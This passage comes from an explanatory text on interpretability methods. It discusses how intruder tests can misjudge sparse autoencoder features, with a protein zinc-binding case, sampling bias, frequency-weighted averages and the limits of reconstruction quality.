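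The pattern may also lie in what the model predicts will come next. Suppose a feature is active whenever the model predicts a number. The marked words might be "costs", "page", "nearly" and "than", which have little in common. A judge could still notice the numbers that follow, unless the excerpt ends too early or the text continues with something else. Showing the judge which words become more likely when researchers amplify the feature would make the pattern easier to see.

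Finally, the judge may lack the necessary knowledge. A feature for a particular chess opening may look like a random selection of moves to someone who doesn't play. In proteins, the residues that hold a zinc ion can be far apart in the chain and come together only when it folds, so even a biologist might not recognise a binding site from 33 residues.

A test can reject a feature that has a real biological association. For example, protein feature 329, the zinc feature, scored 42% and narrowly missed the 50% bar. Yet when it is active on a histidine or cysteine, the two amino acids that Jedryszek and Crook count as zinc-binding, that residue is at an annotated zinc-binding site 33% of the time. This is 6.2 times the rate for all histidines and cysteines (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4).

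Three other zinc features passed, so the judge's ignorance is probably not the main reason for feature 329's low score. Feature 329 is less consistent than the other three. About 39% of the residues it fires on are neither histidine nor cysteine, and its enrichment at zinc sites is the weakest of the four. A middling score therefore seems fair, but a score below the passing threshold doesn't prove that the feature has no meaning. With at least 24 trials, 42% is significantly better than guessing.

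Jedryszek and Crook report database checks for the 17 features that passed the test, but for only one of the 124 that failed, feature 329. That one case does not show how often the test misses an association. Jedryszek and Crook already had descriptions of all 141 features, so checking the other 123 would give a first estimate.

### From sampled features to a whole autoencoder

An average intruder score covers only the features tested, which may differ from the rest of the SAE. Tests often leave out rare features for lack of examples. In the large Gemma SAE described earlier, about 30% of features were rarely active. If a test left out 30% of features and the others averaged 64%, the average over all features could be anywhere from 51% (if the judge would only guess on the missing ones) to 75% (if it would always be right on them).

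The tested sample can also leave out frequent features. Jedryszek and Crook first compared features from a high-frequency band and found that almost none were clearly interpretable. Partly because of this result, they later moved to a lower band, so the pass rate they report does not estimate the rate for the whole SAE.

Even when every feature is tested, the average score gives each one equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose an SAE has 900 rare features with an intruder accuracy of 90%, each active on one token in 10,000, and 100 common features with an accuracy of 30%, each active on one token in ten. The average over features is 84%. But a token has on average ten active common features and only 0.09 active rare ones, so weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 31%. The unweighted average indicates how interpretable a randomly chosen feature is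 likely to be, but the weighted average is more relevant to understanding what the SAE contributes on a particular text.

Neither average includes the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with only four active features per token instead of 32. These reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs did, but their description-based scores were similar. Poor training did affect the scores in another experiment, where SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones.

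Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features, mostly the most frequent ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per token like the SmolLM2 SAEs, recovered 43%. On real language models, it had no such advantage over partly random versions of itself. An intruder test cannot detect this failure, because a concept with no feature in the SAE never appears in a trial.
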